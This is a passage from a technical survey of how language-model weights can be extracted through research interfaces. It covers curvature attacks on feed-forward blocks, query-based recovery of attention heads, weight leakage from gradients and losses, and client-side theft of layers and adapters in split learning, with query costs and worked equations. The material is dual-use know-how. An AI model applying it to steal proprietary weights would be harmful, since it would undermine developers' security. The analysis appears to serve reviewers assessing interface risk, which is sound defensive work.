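| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | 1,024 of 1,024 | 128 of 1,024 | Under 0.001% | 84–97% within one rounding step |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one layer | 512 of 2,048 | 128 of 2,048 | 0.10% | 81% exact |
| Gemma-3-1B, one layer | 1,152 of 1,152 | 1,152 of 1,152 | 0.49% | 59–63% of larger weights exact |
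| Qwen3-0.6B, one layer, 16-bit | 192 of 1,024 | 512 of 1,024 | 4.6% | 2% exact |

Only the Gemma experiment covered a complete block. For Qwen, the team recovered all of the gate and value matrices but only an eighth of the output matrix. The 64-bit results are still at a much larger scale than earlier work. The biggest earlier ReLU network that Shi and Fu cite had 1.2 million weights, while one Qwen block has 9.4 million.

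The 16-bit result is more relevant to a real interface. Even with only 192 of the inputs, the reconstructed block was off by nearly 5 percent. The typical gate direction was almost exact, but the worst had a cosine of 0.05 with its matched unit, so the attack effectively missed that unit. In all, Shi and Fu tested four blocks in the 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic that models normally use. Median errors ranged from 0.3 to 4.6 percent, and no run reproduced every stored weight.

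A thief doesn't need every stored weight, so this failure is only mildly reassuring. The effect of a 5 percent error is harder to judge. Errors could add up across the dozens of blocks in a large model, though retraining might then repair much of the damage. Shi and Fu measured the errors on random inputs, one block at a time, and didn't test how a complete model would perform.

### The cost at the width of a large model

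The full-width Qwen runs used up to 28.5 million block queries, and the partial ones used about 10 million. Shi and Fu estimate that running these queries one after another, at 10 to 100 milliseconds each, would take between 27 hours and 33 days.

The example model has a hidden dimension of 8,192, so the NIST formula gives 2 × 8,192² + 1 queries, or about 134 million, for one set of measurements in one block. The replies would take up 2.2 terabytes, compared with 1.4 gigabytes for the block's weights. All 80 blocks would need about 10.7 billion queries and 176 terabytes. These are minimum figures, because some units may have almost no curvature at the chosen starting point, and the user would have to repeat the measurements elsewhere to find them.

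Shi and Fu use a more efficient way of measuring curvature to extend a partial recovery to more inputs. It doesn't help much at this width, because reaching 8,192 inputs by adding 192 at a time with the same settings would take about 370 million queries.

Researchers can learn much more about a model's weights from block outputs if they can also write activations. Reading the values just before the nonlinear function is still about 16,000 times as efficient, and takes only 8,192 positions.

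The number of requests can also be much smaller than the number of queries. A feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately, so if the interface accepts a different vector at every position, one request with 8,192 positions carries 8,192 queries. About 16,400 requests would then be enough for one block. If the server ran only that block, a modern graphics processor could process them all in minutes. A limit of a few thousand requests a day would delay the user by less than a week.

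The calculations afterwards may be the bigger obstacle. In an ordinary feed-forward block with the example model's widths, the first matrix has 28,672 unknown directions with 8,192 entries each. The NIST team's optimizer found 128 directions with 64 entries each, and not very precisely. Shi and Fu handled thousands of units, but with at most 1,152 inputs. Estimating curvature also requires subtracting nearly equal numbers, which is difficult with 16-bit replies, though Hasan and Vassilev found that larger steps overcame mild rounding and noise.

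### Learning attention from chosen inputs

Attention also has a nonlinear step, softmax, but short inputs make it easy to undo. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, studied a single head that returns one number. They combined its query and key matrices into one matrix *M* and its value and output weights into one vector *v*.

If the user sends a single token, the head can attend only to that token, so the output is the token's vector multiplied by *v*. One query per coordinate gives all of *v*. The user then sends two tokens, with vectors *q* + *u* and *q*. With only two tokens, the share of attention on the first is

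$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u^\top M q}}$$

and the output is *q*ᵀ*v* + α*u*ᵀ*v*. Suppose the user already knows that *q*ᵀ*v* is 1 and *u*ᵀ*v* is 4, and the head returns 4. Then α must be 3/4, and *u*ᵀ*Mq* is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Each query gives one linear equation in the entries of *M*, so *d*² of them determine the matrix, provided that *v* isn't zero.

For a width of 8,192, that comes to 67 million queries. In practice *M* has low rank, because a head's query vectors are much shorter than the hidden dimension, often with only 128 entries. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the number of queries then grows with the rank times the width, instead of the width squared. With a rank of 128, that product is about a million, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. They also prove that the method tolerates small errors in the replies, but the permitted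 error shrinks as the width grows.

Real attention blocks add the results of many heads, and different sets of heads can produce the same total. If two heads have the same *M*, for instance, only the sum of their *v* vectors affects the output. Bhattamishra and colleagues concluded that further assumptions were necessary. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, avoided this problem by merging such heads, which loses nothing that someone copying the model would need.

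Their method sends one token *q* + *u* followed by *m* copies of *q*, and subtracts the output for *q* alone. With *K* heads, the result is

$$R(m)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{c_i\,r_i}{m+r_i},\qquad r_i=e^{u^\top M_i q},\quad c_i=u^\top v_i$$

Adding copies of *q* draws attention away from the first token, at a different rate in each head. By measuring *R* for 2*K* values of *m*, the user can work out every *r_i* and *c_i*. To find which numbers from different experiments belong to the same head, the user repeats the experiment with sums of the chosen vectors, since only numbers from the same head add up correctly.

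This recovers all the heads exactly in 4*Kd*² − 2*K* + 1 queries. If the example model has 64 heads in each layer, that is about 17 billion queries per layer. This count is for an interface that returns a single number per query, and fewer queries might be enough if it returned the whole output vector.

The required precision is a more serious problem. Kim and Kim ran the method with 180-digit arithmetic on models of up to 132,096 parameters, and it recovered every head every time. When they rounded the replies to 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 digits, it succeeded in 99 of 100 runs with two heads and a width of 3. It succeeded in only one of 100 runs with four heads, and in none with eight. An interface that returns 16-bit numbers is far too imprecise for this method.

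The theorems also assume attention without position encoding. With rotary position embedding, identical tokens at different distances get different scores, so Kim and Kim's repeated copies would no longer behave the same way. For now, these results show that, in principle, softmax doesn't hide a head's weights. The reading attacks on attention are much closer to being practical, because a user who can see the attention scores doesn't have to undo softmax or separate the heads.

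### From a single block to the whole model

In both feed-forward studies, the researchers attacked blocks they had isolated on their own machines. Shi and Fu say that nobody has worked out how to get the block outputs these attacks need from a model's final outputs. In an 80-layer model, a user who types prompts can't choose the vector that reaches layer 40, and the remaining 40 layers transform that layer's output before any logits appear.

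Ordinary features of a research interface could close this gap. The most direct is a function that runs one module on a vector the user uploads. Letting the user write a vector just before a block and read the activation just after it, in the same run, is equivalent. As Hasan and Vassilev point out, the residual stream after the block is the block's output plus the vector the user wrote, so the user can subtract that vector to get the output even if the interface doesn't return it.

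The exact position of the write matters more. If the user can write only to the residual stream before the block's normalization step, RMSNorm rescales nearly every vector to a standard size. That rules out most of the very small and very large inputs that Shi and Fu rely on. Normalization also adds curvature, which the NIST attack doesn't separate from the curvature of the block itself.

A user who can write a vector into a block and switch off every later block may not need to read activations. With the later blocks off, the residual stream after the target block goes straight to the final normalization and projection. The user can recover the projection by writing one-entry vectors, as described above, and then work backwards from the logits to the normalized stream. A second run, with a known vector added just before the final normalization, would reveal the one missing piece, the stream's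 length. Writing, switching off blocks and returning full logits might each look acceptable when reviewed separately, but together they provide the access that both feed-forward attacks assume. Nobody appears to have tested this method, and rounding would add some error at each stage.

Recovering a block's weights is much harder if the later blocks have to stay on, except near the end of the model. Only the final normalization and projection follow the last feed-forward block, so a user who can write to its input and read full logits has almost direct access to it. After recovering that block, the user could try to fit the one before it by running candidate weights through the known part of the model. The 2020 attack on ReLU networks recovered layers in the opposite order, starting from the input, and its 64-bit arithmetic kept errors small enough to continue. With 16-bit replies, errors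 in the recovered layers might make the next one impossible to fit after only a few steps, but no published experiment has measured how far a user could get.

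## Interfaces that return gradients

A user who can write activations can change one coordinate of a vector at a time and see how the output responds. A gradient gives the effect of a small change in each coordinate, all in one reply. The server computes it by backpropagation, working back from the output through the layers. NNsight already gives users the gradients of every module, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, but only for models with public weights.

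### Data leakage and weight leakage

Most papers on "gradient leakage" are about whether gradients reveal the data used to compute them. For instance, several hospitals might train a model together by sharing gradients but not patient records. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that someone who receives the gradients can reconstruct the training data. The attacker starts with random data, computes its gradient, and keeps adjusting the data until its gradient matches the shared one. This method recovered small photographs almost exactly and sentences with only a few wrong words.

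*What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, October 2026) measured how much gradients help an attacker who already sees activations. Politis and Pappas split GPT-2 between a client, which holds private text and runs the first six layers, and a server, which runs the rest. The attacker recovered 94.20 percent of the client's tokens from activations alone and 97.38 percent from activations and gradients together. The share of 32-token documents recovered without errors rose from 13.71 to 37.77 percent.

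In both studies, the attacker wanted the data and already had the weights of the layers that processed it, or a close public copy. A research user, by contrast, wrote the text and wants the weights. A gradient depends on both, so someone who knows one can try to solve for the other. But a high rate of text recovery doesn't show that the weights are easy to recover. Clients who use gradients to steal the server's layers are a separate problem. A research interface is open to the kind of data leak in these studies only if it returns gradients for text the user hasn't seen, such as the developer's training data.

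### Recovering small networks from input gradients

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied how companies can leak a model itself when they explain its decisions by showing which parts of an input mattered most. The simplest such explanation is the input gradient.

One gradient reveals the weights of a linear model. If the output is 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂, the gradient is (2, −3) at every input, and those are the weights.

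A two-layer ReLU network takes more work. If it has *d* inputs, *h* units and a single output, its gradient is a sum with one term for each active unit. The unit from the earlier example, 5·ReLU(2*x*₁ − 4*x*₂), adds (10, −20) to the gradient when it is active and nothing when it isn't. If this unit is active at one of two nearby inputs but not the other, subtracting one gradient from the other cancels the other units' terms and leaves exactly (10, −20) or (−10, 20).

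Milli and colleagues draw a random line through the input space and repeatedly halve a segment of the line until they have two very close points with different gradients. The difference between those gradients gives the product of one unit's weights, but not its sign. After finding all *h* units, they work out the signs by solving linear equations in the network's outputs.

They prove that this takes on the order of *h* log *h* queries. The network has about *dh* weights and each gradient has *d* numbers, so no method could use many fewer than *h* queries. Ordinary queries return one number each, so a user needs at least on the order of *dh* of them. Gradients save roughly a factor of *d*, ignoring the logarithm. The *dh* lower bound assumes one number per query, so it doesn't apply to a transformer block that returns 8,192, although the known attacks on such blocks still have to change the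 input coordinates separately.

The proof also assumes that the units' incoming weight vectors are linearly independent, which is impossible when a block has more units than inputs, as in the example model (28,672 units and 8,192 inputs). But only the step that finds the signs uses this assumption. Finding the weight vectors themselves only requires that no two are parallel. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) later gave a polynomial-time algorithm that uses only ordinary queries, so an attacker doesn't need gradients for networks of this kind.

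Smooth functions such as SiLU have no sudden switches, but gradients should also speed up the curvature attack by Hasan and Vassilev. The change in a gradient after a small step gives a column of the Hessian. A user could therefore use 8,193 gradients to measure the Hessian of any mixture of outputs. At the example model's width, the 16 mixtures in the NIST experiments would take about 131,000 gradients, compared with 134 million ordinary queries. A block with 28,672 units would probably need more mixtures, and nobody appears to have tried this.

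Milli and colleagues also tested a method that works for any architecture. They trained a second model to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Original model | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, digits | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 10 | 1,000 |
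| Convolutional network, photographs | 100 | 10,000 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, photographs | About a tenth as many | – |

Gradients helped even more when the user had no suitable images and sent random noise instead. On the digits, the copy of the convolutional network reached 84 percent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained on outputs alone reached 71 percent after 10,000. Smoothing the gradients by averaging them over slightly altered inputs made almost no difference.

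The researchers judged these functional copies by their accuracy, not their weights. The savings are smaller when measured in data instead of queries. A gradient for a digit image has at least 784 numbers, so 10 gradients carry about as much data as 1,000 replies with ten class scores each. Gradients helped least with the two deepest networks, and they helped very little when a ResNet-18 was trained to copy a VGG11.

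Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *SoK*, a later survey of 25 attacks that use model explanations. They write that a service can hide its parameters and still offer gradients with "near-white-box learning value". They cite an attack by Miura and colleagues that copied a photograph classifier to 81 percent accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while a similar method without gradients took 20 million. Both this attack and the one by Milli and colleagues targeted image classifiers, which are far smaller than large language models.

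### Reading the final projection from the loss

In a language model, gradients can reveal one large matrix almost directly. Training software measures a prediction with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, called the target. Dong and Chang (2025), in *From Projection to Prediction*, give the gradient of this loss at *g*, the vector that enters the final projection. For target *t*, it is

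$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial g} = W^\top p - W_t$$

Here *p* is the list of next-token probabilities and *W_t* is the target's row of *W*. The first term is the average of all the rows, weighted by probability. It depends on the prompt but not on the target, so a user who keeps the prompt and changes only the target can cancel it:

$$\frac{\partial L_s}{\partial g} - \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial g} = W_t - W_s$$

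If a vocabulary has three tokens and a prompt gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the weighted average of the rows in the table is (2, 1).

| Target | True row of *W* | Gradient | Gradient with its sign flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B | (0, 3) | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) |
| C | (0, −1) | (2, 2) | (−2, −2) |

Each flipped gradient is the true row minus (2, 1). The user doesn't know this shared vector, but subtracting it from every row doesn't change the softmax output, so the flipped gradients work as a final projection without correction. Biswas and colleagues point out that classifiers that return only labels also allow such a shared shift.

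For the example model, a user would need one gradient for each of the 128,000 tokens, or 2.1 gigabytes of replies. Full logits require the same amount of data but reveal the matrix only up to the unknown matrix *G*, whereas gradients reveal it in the model's own coordinates, apart from the shared vector. With gradients, the user also doesn't have to solve equations, so rounding errors don't grow.

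A user can cover the whole vocabulary in 17 requests if the interface accepts targets separately from the text. The final vector at each position affects only the prediction at that position, so one text of 8,192 tokens can carry 8,192 targets. The user sends the text once with the same reference target at every position, then 16 more times with different targets.

A user who also gets full probabilities can then work out the final vector behind any prompt, in the model's own coordinates, without permission to read activations. In models that use a single matrix as both the embedding table and the final projection, the same gradients reveal the embeddings up to the shared vector.

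How much a gradient reveals also depends on what is differentiated. Interpretability researchers often study a logit, or the difference between two logits, instead of a loss. The gradient of token *t*'s logit at *g* is exactly *W_t*, so there is no shared vector left to find.

### Taking the gradient before normalization

The model families surveyed in *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) all normalize the residual stream just before the final projection. An interface might return the gradient on the other side of that step, at the unnormalized stream *x*. From the derivative of RMSNorm in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026), leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the gradient there is

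$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{r}\left(I-\frac{x x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)\big(\gamma \odot (W^\top p - W_t)\big)$$

where *r* is the stream's overall size and γ holds the learned normalization weights, which the user can leave multiplied into *W*. The size *r* is the same for every target. The matrix in brackets removes the part of the gradient that points along *x*, because making the stream longer or shorter doesn't change the normalized vector.

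In the three-token example, B and C are equally likely although their rows differ in the second entry. The final vector must therefore point along the first axis. If taken before normalization, the three gradients would have first entries of zero and would be (0, 0), (0, −2) and (0, 2), times a common factor.

In a real model this hides only one direction out of 8,192. The user can recover the missing information from a second prompt whose residual stream points in a different direction, and the overall scale from the log-probabilities of two tokens. Every gradient is perpendicular to *x*, so a user with gradients for enough targets can also find the direction of the residual stream, because it is the only direction perpendicular to all of them.

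### Gradients from deeper layers

At layer 40 of the example model, the gradient has passed back through 40 later layers. By changing the target about 8,192 times, a user could work out how the final vector responds to every small change at that hook point, for the last position of one prompt. This would give a matrix of 67 million numbers, but the matrix mixes the weights of all 40 later layers, and nobody has shown how to separate them.

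Two hook points can remove the mixing. If a matrix *M* turns *x* into *y*, the gradients on its two sides satisfy

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = M^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

This is a linear equation in the entries of *M*, like the one that relates the matrix's input and output activations. A user with enough independent pairs of gradients can solve for *M*. A reviewer should treat a pair of gradients on either side of a single matrix like a pair of activations.

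Activations and gradients together can be more revealing than either alone. In a standard feed-forward block, let *z_j* be the value that unit *j* passes to the nonlinear function φ. The derivative of the block's output *i* with respect to that value is

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial z_j} = (W_2)_{ij}\,\phi'(z_j)$$

A user who can read *z_j* knows φ′(*z_j*) and can divide by it unless it is zero. The gradient of one output then gives 28,672 weights, and 8,192 such gradients give the whole matrix.

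*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang et al., 2025) uses a similar relation to break TaylorMLP, a scheme that lets people run a model without seeing all of its weights. TaylorMLP replaces each weight in the last matrix of every feed-forward block with several coefficients, each equal to the weight times a different derivative of φ, evaluated at a hidden point. An attacker can divide one coefficient by another to cancel the weight, solve the resulting equation for the hidden point, and then compute the weight.

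On six OPT and Llama-2 models, the attack recovered between 99.76 and 100 percent of the hidden weights to within 1 percent. It recovered 2.8 billion weights from Llama-2 13B in under ten minutes, at an estimated cost of $0.22. The attackers had a released file with derivatives of several orders, more than a gradient interface would normally return. Still, the attack shows that solving for even billions of weights from derivatives is cheap.

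### What weight gradients contain

The weight gradient of a matrix adds up one outer product for each of a text's *n* tokens:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\,x_i^\top$$

Here *x_i* is the matrix's input vector at position *i*, and δ_*i*, the backward signal, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at that position. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) uses these vectors to study how language models store facts.

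A text with one input token makes the vectors easy to see. If the input is (1, 2) and the backward signal is (3, −1), the weight gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&6\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row of the matrix is a multiple of (1, 2), and every column is a multiple of (3, −1). The user learns the directions of the two vectors but not their lengths, since (2, 4) and (1.5, −0.5) would give the same matrix. If the layer also has a bias, the bias's gradient is the backward signal, which determines both lengths.

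A user can find the exact input to the final projection by changing the target. The backward signal there is *p* with 1 subtracted from the target's entry. In the three-token example, the row for token A is −0.5*g* when A is the target and 0.5*g* when B is, so the difference is *g*. Dividing each non-target row by *g* gives that token's probability. An interface that returns this one weight gradient therefore also reveals the final activations and, up to a shared constant, the logits. With 8,192 independent final vectors, the user can solve for *W* up to the same shared vector as before.

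For a text with one input token, a full weight gradient reveals the direction of the input and backward signal for every matrix except the query and key matrices. Their gradients are zero because a lone token can attend only to itself. Longer texts can give these matrices nonzero gradients, but they mix the vectors from different positions. Returning weight gradients therefore comes close to giving read access to activations and gradients at most hook points, even if the developer has refused access to both.

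The size of the replies is a practical obstacle. One full gradient takes up 140 gigabytes, so 8,192 of them would take up 1.1 petabytes. The replies can be much smaller if the interface lets users request part of a gradient. For a text with one input token, one row and one column of the gradient for a feed-forward matrix are enough to calculate the rest, so the user needs about 37,000 numbers instead of 235 million.

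Averaging over many texts wouldn't hide the individual gradients either. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, recovered up to 80.2 percent of other participants' sentences exactly from averaged gradients. Each time they identified a sentence, they subtracted its gradient to expose the rest. They knew the weights, which a research user doesn't, but a research user picks the texts and can request two averages that differ in one text, then subtract one from the other. An adapter from fine-tuning accumulates many gradients, so it contains related information.

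### From a full gradient to a single loss

The table compares four kinds of reply for the example model and a 1,000-token text. As before, the minimum is only the number of texts needed for the replies to have room for all the weights, at 16 bits per number.

| Reply | Numbers returned | Minimum texts | What the user can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight gradient | 70 billion | About 6 | Much of the input and backward signal at most matrices |
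| Gradient at one hook point | 8.2 million | 8,500 | The final projection if the hook point is at the end, or a mixture of later layers if it is deeper |
| One saliency score per token | 1,000 | 70 million | A one-number summary of each token's gradient |
| Scalar loss | 1 | 70 billion | The log-probability of a chosen token |

The minimum for a full gradient is about six texts instead of one because a 1,000-token text limits the rank of each matrix's gradient to 1,000.

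A saliency score per token is much safer than a gradient by this count, because it reduces 8,192 numbers to one. The finding that smoothed gradients leaked as much as raw ones doesn't apply here, since a smoothed gradient still has a number for every input coordinate. But the score's safety also depends on its formula. One common score multiplies the gradient by the vector it belongs to, entry by entry, and adds up the results. At the final vector, that equals the average logit minus the target's logit, so someone could recover every logit, up to a shared constant, by changing the target.

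A scalar loss also reveals the log-probability of any token in the vocabulary, because the loss for a single prediction is minus the log-probability of whichever token the user names as the target. A service that shows only the five likeliest tokens doesn't offer this choice. Recovering the example model's final projection from losses would take about 1.05 billion of them, and the result would still include the unknown matrix *G*. If the interface averages the loss over a text, the user can subtract the losses of two texts that differ only in their last token. The other terms cancel, although rounding then hides more of the difference.

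Withholding gradients from a user who can write activations and read losses mainly raises the number of queries they need. Milli and colleagues show that a user can estimate a gradient from ordinary outputs by changing each input coordinate slightly. Applied to activations, this method can estimate a gradient at a hook point from 8,193 losses, although rounding would make the estimate crude at 16-bit precision.

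## Evidence from split learning, where two parties exchange activations and gradients

Split learning, a kind of distributed training, already gives outsiders much of the access that a rich research interface would. Two parties each hold some of a model's layers and train it together by sending each other activations and gradients. The method suits data owners such as hospitals, which can't hand over patient records and may not have the hardware to train a large model alone. Researchers have attacked it since 2020, mostly to recover private data but sometimes to copy the other party's layers.

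### One training step

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*. The client, which holds the data, runs a text through the first few layers and sends the resulting activations and the correct answers to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss and works backwards to the split, updating its own layers. It then sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which the client uses to update the first layers.

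With a language model, sending the correct answers reveals the text, because the answers are the text shifted by one token. A U-shaped split avoids this because the client also holds the last layers and computes the loss itself.

| | Two-part split | U-shaped split |
|---|---|---|
| Client holds | First layers | First and last layers |
| Server holds | All later layers | Middle layers |
| Client sends | Activations and correct answers | Activations, then a gradient |
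| Server returns | A gradient | Activations, then a gradient |

The client in a U-shaped split has chosen-input access to the server's layers in both directions. Suppose the server holds a single matrix:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

If the client uploads the activations (1, 0), the server returns (2, 0), the first column of *M*. If the client then uploads the gradient (1, 0), the server returns (2, 1), the first row. A real server has many nonlinear layers, so its replies combine weights from many layers.

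The amount of data is only a small obstacle to recovering the weights. If the server held 64 of the example model's 80 layers, it would have about 54 billion secret weights. Each position would return 16,384 numbers, half of them activations and half gradients, so the client would need at least about 3.3 million positions to get as many numbers as there are secret weights. A fine-tuning run can easily use more text than that. But as with logits, having enough numbers doesn't give the client a way to solve for the weights.

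### Who attacks whom

In a research interface, the developer is in the server's position and the user is in the client's, so an attack by the user on the weights would be a client attacking a server. In most attacks on split learning, the server tries to recover the client's data. In *What Does the Server See?* (2026), for example, the server reconstructs users' prompts from the activations of Qwen3 and Falcon3 models.

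Recovering text is a separate problem from recovering weights, and attackers who target language models often start with the client's weights or a close public copy. In the split GPT-2 experiment, which Politis and Pappas (2026) also report in *LLM-Attack Suite*, an attacker recovered 37.77 percent of documents exactly with the public version of the client's layers and 58.55 percent with the client's fine-tuned layers.

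Recent surveys contain little about clients that copy the server's layers. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, list keeping each party's model confidential among the main goals of split learning, but they group attacks into inference of private data, poisoning and backdoors. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, include "functionality stealing", in which a server imitates the client's layers, but they classify it as data reconstruction because the server can use the imitation to recover the client's inputs.

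Liu and colleagues cover language models specifically. None of their seven classes of attack involves a client stealing the server's weights. The attacks they mark as designed for or tested on language models, such as BiSR, reconstruct the client's text. This gap probably reflects researchers' concerns, since the field developed around protecting the client's data. A lack of published thefts from split language models therefore doesn't show that theft is hard.

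### Servers that copy the client's layers

The early experiments on model theft used small image classifiers. In *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022; first released in 2021), the server knows the architecture of the client's layers and receives the activations the client sends. It doesn't have the layers' weights or the input images, so it has to guess both.

The server starts with random images and a randomly initialized copy of the client's layers. It adjusts the images to bring the copy's activations closer to the client's, then keeps the images fixed and adjusts the copy's weights. It repeats both steps until the match stops improving. The table gives the accuracy of the copies on new images. These figures must be for the copied layers joined to the server's own, since the client's layers can't classify images alone.

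| Layers held by the client | Handwritten digits (original 98%) | Clothing (original 88%) | Small photographs (original 71%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 86.1% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 55.2% |
| 6 | 63.3% | 16.1% | 18.5% |

Random guessing among ten classes would score 10 percent, so the attack had almost stopped working on two of the three datasets at six layers. Gao and Zhang (2023), in *PCAT*, found that it did poorly with even fewer layers on VGG16, a larger image network. With only two layers on the client's side, the copy scored 22.1 percent on the photographs.

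Gao and Zhang's own attack needs neither the client's architecture nor its activations. The server collects a labelled dataset for the same task, 0.1 to 5 percent the size of the client's. It puts new layers in front of its own trained layers and trains only the new ones until the combined model answers correctly. Gao and Zhang got better results by doing this during the joint training, so that the new layers learned from each successive version of the server's layers. With two layers on the client's side, the copies were 1.09 percentage points less accurate than the original on digits, 4.78 on the small photographs and 3.49 on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs.

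The attack works because the server's layers were trained to use the particular activations that the client's layers produce, which narrows down what the missing layers can be. It could also put at risk any developer who releases most of a model and keeps a few layers secret. It matters less for a research interface that releases no layers.

### Clients that copy the server's layers

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, studied model theft by clients, which is closer to the case of a research interface. Several clients trained VGG-11, an image network with 11 layers, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Each client knew the first layers exactly and knew the architecture of the server's layers. The server returned gradients but no predictions.

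In one of their attacks, the client starts with random noise and picks a label, such as "dog". It changes the noise using the returned gradients until the server's loss for that label is low. After collecting many such images, it trains a copy of the server's layers on them. A variant trains a generator to produce the images. In a third attack, the client requests gradients for real images from a similar dataset, once for each possible label, and trains a copy to produce the same gradients.

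The team also tested clients who had 1,000 of the original training images. The table shows the accuracy of the copies when the server started from a pretrained model, so its weights barely changed during the attack. The original model scored 91.9 percent.

| What the client used | 2 server layers | 5 server layers | 8 server layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, starting from noise | 91.6% | 83.5% | 35.5% |
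| Gradients and a generator | 91.9% | 84.9% | 18.8% |
| Gradients and similar images | 92.0% | 80.3% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 training images, no gradients | 92.1% | 90.8% | 70.3% |
| 1,000 training images and gradients | 92.0% | 90.5% | 71.3% |
| 1,000 training images, without the client's layers | 49.6% | 49.6% | 49.6% |

Li and colleagues present their work as theft through gradients. In their best-known result, the client's copy of a five-layer server part reached over 90 percent accuracy, but the client did slightly better there without gradients than with them. Already having the first six layers helped most, raising accuracy from 49.6 to 90.8 percent. The first three rows are better evidence that gradients leak, since the client had no original training images and still reached 80 to 85 percent with five server layers.

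The gradient attacks were also less accurate when the server trained its layers from scratch, because its replies to the same input kept changing. With five server layers, accuracy fell from 80.3 to 12.1 percent for the gradient-matching attack and from 83.5 to 35.6 percent for the attack from noise. A research interface normally serves a model with fixed weights, so these attacks would be easier for its users.

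A research interface would probably return predictions too. When Li and colleagues let the client receive predictions, older copying methods were very accurate even when the server held many layers, provided that the client had similar images and could send enough queries. Copies fell further short of the original on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a client with 1,000 training images made a copy of five server layers that was more than 20 percentage points less accurate than the original. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the gap was about 10 points even with two server layers, though the network was different.

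A follow-up, *EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), reduced the data a client needs. The target was again VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. With 50 training images, the attack copied a five-layer server part and lost 7 percent in accuracy. With no training images, the copy scored 81.3 percent, compared with 45.5 percent for the best earlier method.

### Parties that send forged messages

All of these attackers could get what they needed from messages that the protocol allows. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) showed how much more a party can learn by sending forged messages. In its feature-space hijacking attack, the server drops the agreed task and sends the client gradients for a different one. Over many steps, these gradients train the client's layers to produce activations that the server can already turn back into images. The server needs public images similar to the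 client's, such as other faces, but doesn't need to know the client's architecture or even the original task.

This attack recovers data but not weights. Gao and Zhang point out that it can't copy the client's layers, because the forged gradients have ruined them. It also works only if the client's layers are continually updated using what the attacker sends, so it doesn't apply to a research interface with fixed weights. But it is a reason not to judge an interface by the requests an honest researcher would make, because users who can upload activations or gradients can send values that no real text would produce.

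### Copying a secret adapter on a public language model

The most relevant experiment is in *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which considers a company that adapts RoBERTa-large, an old and small public language model, to a customer's task. The company wants to hide its LoRA adapter from the customer, and the customer wants to hide its labelled examples from the company. The adapter is in the model's last eight layers. Its shape and position are public, and only its weights are secret.

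The researchers attacked three existing protocols for this kind of training. One, SAP, is a form of split learning that shows the customer hidden representations, which are the activations leaving the adapted layers. The other two, PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning, use cryptography and show only logits. In each case, the customer creates a new adapter of the same shape and trains it to minimize

$$\sum_t \lVert g(X_t;\hat\theta)-o_t\rVert^2$$

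where *X_t* is the batch of sentences at step *t*, *o_t* is what the protocol returned for it, and *g* is what the public model would return with the copied adapter θ̂. The customer can compute *g* at home because every other weight is public.

The table shows how often the copy and the secret adapter gave the same answer on test sentences when the customer used the replies from a single training step with 32 examples. The first column of results is a baseline, a model the customer trained on its own examples without the protocol. The logits are from PrivTuner.

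| Task | Trained without the protocol | Hidden representations | Logits | Logits, with 512 extra sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 90.6% | 99.2% | 93.2% | 97.8% |
| Yelp (sentiment of business reviews) | 92.2% | 99.5% | 93.8% | 98.3% |
| AG News (topic of a news story) | 89.8% | 98.6% | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 72.4% | 93.0% | 66.7% | 87.8% |

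The baseline's 90.6 percent agreement makes the copy's 99.2 percent less impressive, but the copy still reduced disagreements from 9.4 percent of sentences to 0.8 percent. The copy was also more accurate than the baseline, the customer's own model. On SST-2, the copy was correct 90.6 percent of the time, about the same as the secret adapter, compared with 86.4 percent for the baseline. On RTE, the hardest task, the copy scored 74.8 percent and the baseline 65.1 percent. The company had trained its adapter on up to 4,000 labelled examples, and the customer got most of the benefit of those examples without seeing them.

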